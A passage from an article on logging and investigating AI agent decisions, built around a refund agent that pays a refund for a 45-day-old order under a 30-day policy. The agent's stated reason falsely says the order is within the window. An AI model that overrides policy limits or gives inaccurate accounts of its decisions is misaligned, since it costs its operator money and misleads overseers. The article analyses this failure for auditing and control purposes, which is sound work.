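|---|---|---|---|
| Model, prompt and settings | Exact model version; agent 2.3.0; instructions version 14; temperature 1.0 | Observed | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.agent.version`, `gen_ai.request.temperature`; custom attribute for the instructions' version |
| Exact context | Everything sent in the third model call, including the plea, the date 09/10 and both policies | Observed | `gen_ai.system_instructions` and `gen_ai.input.messages`, or a reference to stored text |
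| Document versions | Policy 7, with a 30-day limit; policy 6, with a 60-day limit, replaced but still searchable | Observed | `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` for the IDs; custom attributes for versions |
| Available actions | Look up an order, search policies, issue or decline a refund, or reply | Observed | `gen_ai.tool.definitions` |
| Chosen action | `issue_refund`, with the order number and amount | Observed | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` |
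| Authority | The agent may pay up to €200 without human approval | Observed | Custom attributes on the payment span |
| Stated reason | "The order is within the refund window, so I can issue the refund." | Self-reported | `gen_ai.output.messages` |
| Replay handle | Location of the saved request, tool results, and order and policy data as they stood | Observed | Custom attribute |
| Outcome | The payment service confirms that it paid the customer | Observed | Custom event |
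| Compliance | The order was 45 days old and the limit is 30, so the refund broke the policy | Inferred | `gen_ai.evaluation.*` event |
| What the decision depended on | Refunds in 18 of 20 unchanged replays, 3 of 20 without the old policy and 17 of 20 without the plea | Tested by intervention | Custom event |

The stated reason and the replay result are very different kinds of evidence about why the agent issued the refund. An engineer would learn from the stated reason only that the agent wrote that the order qualified. The replay result would show her that deleting the old policy should prevent most such refunds. If the record did not label the two, another model summarizing it could easily quote the agent's sentence as the cause.

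The authority field records whether the agent had permission to act, which is separate from whether the policy allowed the action. Here, the agent had permission to pay the refund even though the policy ruled it out. Ren and colleagues describe a design, Authority-Inference Separation, that ties permission more closely to policy. The model can only propose an action, and ordinary code checks the policy and approvals before issuing a single-use token for that exact transaction. In a small test with 36 unauthorised requests, an agent without such checks accepted all 36, an agent with the rules in its prompt accepted 20, and the separated design accepted none while still allowing all eight valid requests. A check like this would have stopped the refund and recorded which rule it broke.

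The last two rows become available only after the run. OpenTelemetry ends a span when its operation ends, so later findings need events of their own that carry the original IDs:

```
event: shop.decision.replay
  trace_id, span_id: those of the third model call
  shop.replay.change: removed policy 6
  shop.replay.unchanged: 18 refunds in 20 runs
  shop.replay.changed: 3 refunds in 20 runs
  shop.evidence.label: tested_by_intervention
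```

Any OpenTelemetry backend could store this event, but another company's software couldn't interpret the `shop` fields. Shared field names would solve that problem. *AgentOps Failure Observability* (Pei, 2026), a draft in the format of the internet's technical standards, includes sample records for an early anomaly and for attributing a failure. The draft has no official standing and expires in January 2027.

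### Storage and sampling

Text is cheap to store if the software saves each message only once. Suppose that each of n model calls adds c tokens to the conversation. Saving the whole input of every call takes

c(1 + 2 + … + n) = cn(n + 1)/2

tokens, while saving each message once takes cn. The first method uses (n + 1)/2 times as much space, or 5.5 times as much for ten calls.

Vispute and Kadam estimate that an AER for a ten-step investigation takes 25 to 130 KB, compared with 560 KB for saved states that each repeat the whole history. This makes the AER 4 to 22 times smaller, but the estimate comes from a stylised example, not measured runs. Removing the repetition from the saved states could achieve much of the same reduction without a new format.

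The refund run contains about 3,200 distinct tokens, or 13 KB of text. At 10,000 sessions a day, the retailer would collect about 24 GB in six months. A coding agent that reads a million tokens per run would produce about 7 TB from the same number of runs. Replaying a run also requires the order and policy data as they stood at the time of the run. A database that keeps old versions can look these up by timestamp, so the retailer doesn't have to copy them into every record.

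Trace sampling would save little money here and lose most of the evidence. If the retailer keeps a random share s of its traces and the agent makes k wrong refunds, the chance of keeping at least one is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If the retailer keeps traces of a random 1 percent of runs and the agent makes 20 wrong refunds, the chance that the traces include at least one of them is 18 percent. The agent would have to make 299 wrong refunds for that chance to reach 95 percent. It would be better to keep every run that moves money, plus a random sample of the others. The sample should include refused refunds so that investigators can compare them with the payments.

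Retention matters as much as sampling. The AER's reference software keeps 50 records by default and deletes them after 14 days. If a mistake surfaces a month later, its record will be gone unless someone marked it for keeping.

### Personal data and deleted evidence

For the refund agent, privacy is a better reason than cost to limit the record. The context contains a customer's account of losing her job, and storing a second copy in a monitoring system increases the risk that someone will steal or misuse it. Independent capture can add to that risk. AgentSight reads the traffic between the program and the model, so it would record her message even if the program's own logging removed it.

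*From Agent Traces to Trust* recommends collecting less, restricting access, encrypting traces and limiting how long they are kept. Each of these measures can hinder an investigation. For example, replacing a customer's plea with the label "customer describes hardship" would preserve a clue that a simple filter would delete, but an engineer couldn't use the label to replay the model's response to the plea.

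The retailer could reduce the conflict by keeping the full text for only a short period, under strict access rules. During that time, it could check every refund against the policy and run replays for those that fail. It could then delete the personal text and keep the replay results, the document versions and the outcome. This would protect the customer and preserve the main finding, but nobody could investigate new questions about her message after the deletion.

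Deleting text also complicates protection against tampering. A hash is a short code computed from data, and any change to the data changes the code. A company can chain its records so that each one's code depends on the code before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, mᵢ, H(tᵢ))

Here H is the hash function, mᵢ is the metadata of record i and tᵢ is its text. If the company gives the latest code to an outside party, it can't later change, remove or reorder records without detection. It can still delete the text tᵢ, because the chain needs only the text's hash. An auditor could then confirm that a customer message had existed but couldn't read it. The survey suggests this general approach of protecting a trace's structure instead of its full contents, but warns that disclosing only part of a record may leave out what an auditor needs to check.

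### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must make the system's operation traceable to a degree that suits its purpose. *Article 12* lists three uses for them: identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and supporting monitoring by the organisation that uses the system.

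These duties don't apply yet. Under the dates amended in 2026, *Article 12* will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. A shop's refund agent doesn't appear to fall into either group, so the retailer would probably have no duty under this article.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't require an explanation of each decision. It specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, and leaves other providers to decide which events are relevant. A provider could plausibly comply by logging inputs, actions and errors without showing what a decision depended on. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that such logs are not enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear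 roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. It proposes adding a minimum record of the interaction. That proposal relies on an interpretation of the law's purpose, since the text refers only to events.

According to Ren and colleagues, the Act requires companies to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months. American broker-dealers must either store records where nobody can overwrite them or keep an audit trail from which they can recreate altered and deleted records. Ren and colleagues point out that neither rule settles whether an agent's prompts, memory changes and reasoning count as records that a firm must keep.

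### Is a new format necessary?

Many engineers would argue that a team doesn't need a separate record of decisions if it saves the full content of every model and tool call with ordinary telemetry and analyses it when a question comes up. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents that works roughly this way. OpenTelemetry-based software records each agent's model and tool calls, so engineers can trace a wrong answer back to the call or routing choice responsible. The agents keep separate logs, which engineers have to join to follow a request between agents, but a shared trace ID would fix that.

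Ordinary logs can also hold plans. In a sample log from *Agent System Operations* (2026), a survey of tools for running agents, a planning agent divides a refund request into a policy check, a call to the refund service and a verification. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that developers can add custom fields to traces and build software to extract reasons from them. They object that every team will do this differently, which they compare to keeping customers' addresses in free-text notes instead of separate columns for city, state and zip code.

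Another advantage of full text is that nobody has to choose the questions in advance. If the retailer discovers next year that its agent is too generous to customers who write in capitals, it can search the old messages. A format with fields for intent and inference won't record the capitals unless the agent happened to mention them.

Asking the agent to fill in such fields may also change its behaviour, because writing down its intent before each tool call gives it more text to base the call on. Vispute and Kadam see this as a benefit and say it often improves the agent's responses. But a team that switches the feature on only for an investigation would be studying a slightly different agent from the one it normally runs.

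Relying on later analysis is harder to justify when the trace lacks the necessary facts. A model can't determine from a saved prompt who approved the agent's spending limit, whether somebody has since edited policy 6, or what the order database contained that day. Later analysis can also be wrong. The model that read the Hugging Face transcripts tended to adopt the attackers' point of view, and the models that diagnosed natural failures usually picked the wrong step.

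On balance, the retailer can investigate its refund without a new format. It needs full content capture for runs that move money, a few custom fields for versions, authority and outcomes, and a saved state that it can replay. Fields that record the agent's own reasons are more useful to a company that wants to count patterns across thousands of runs, if it labels the reasons as self-reported and checks a sample by replay.
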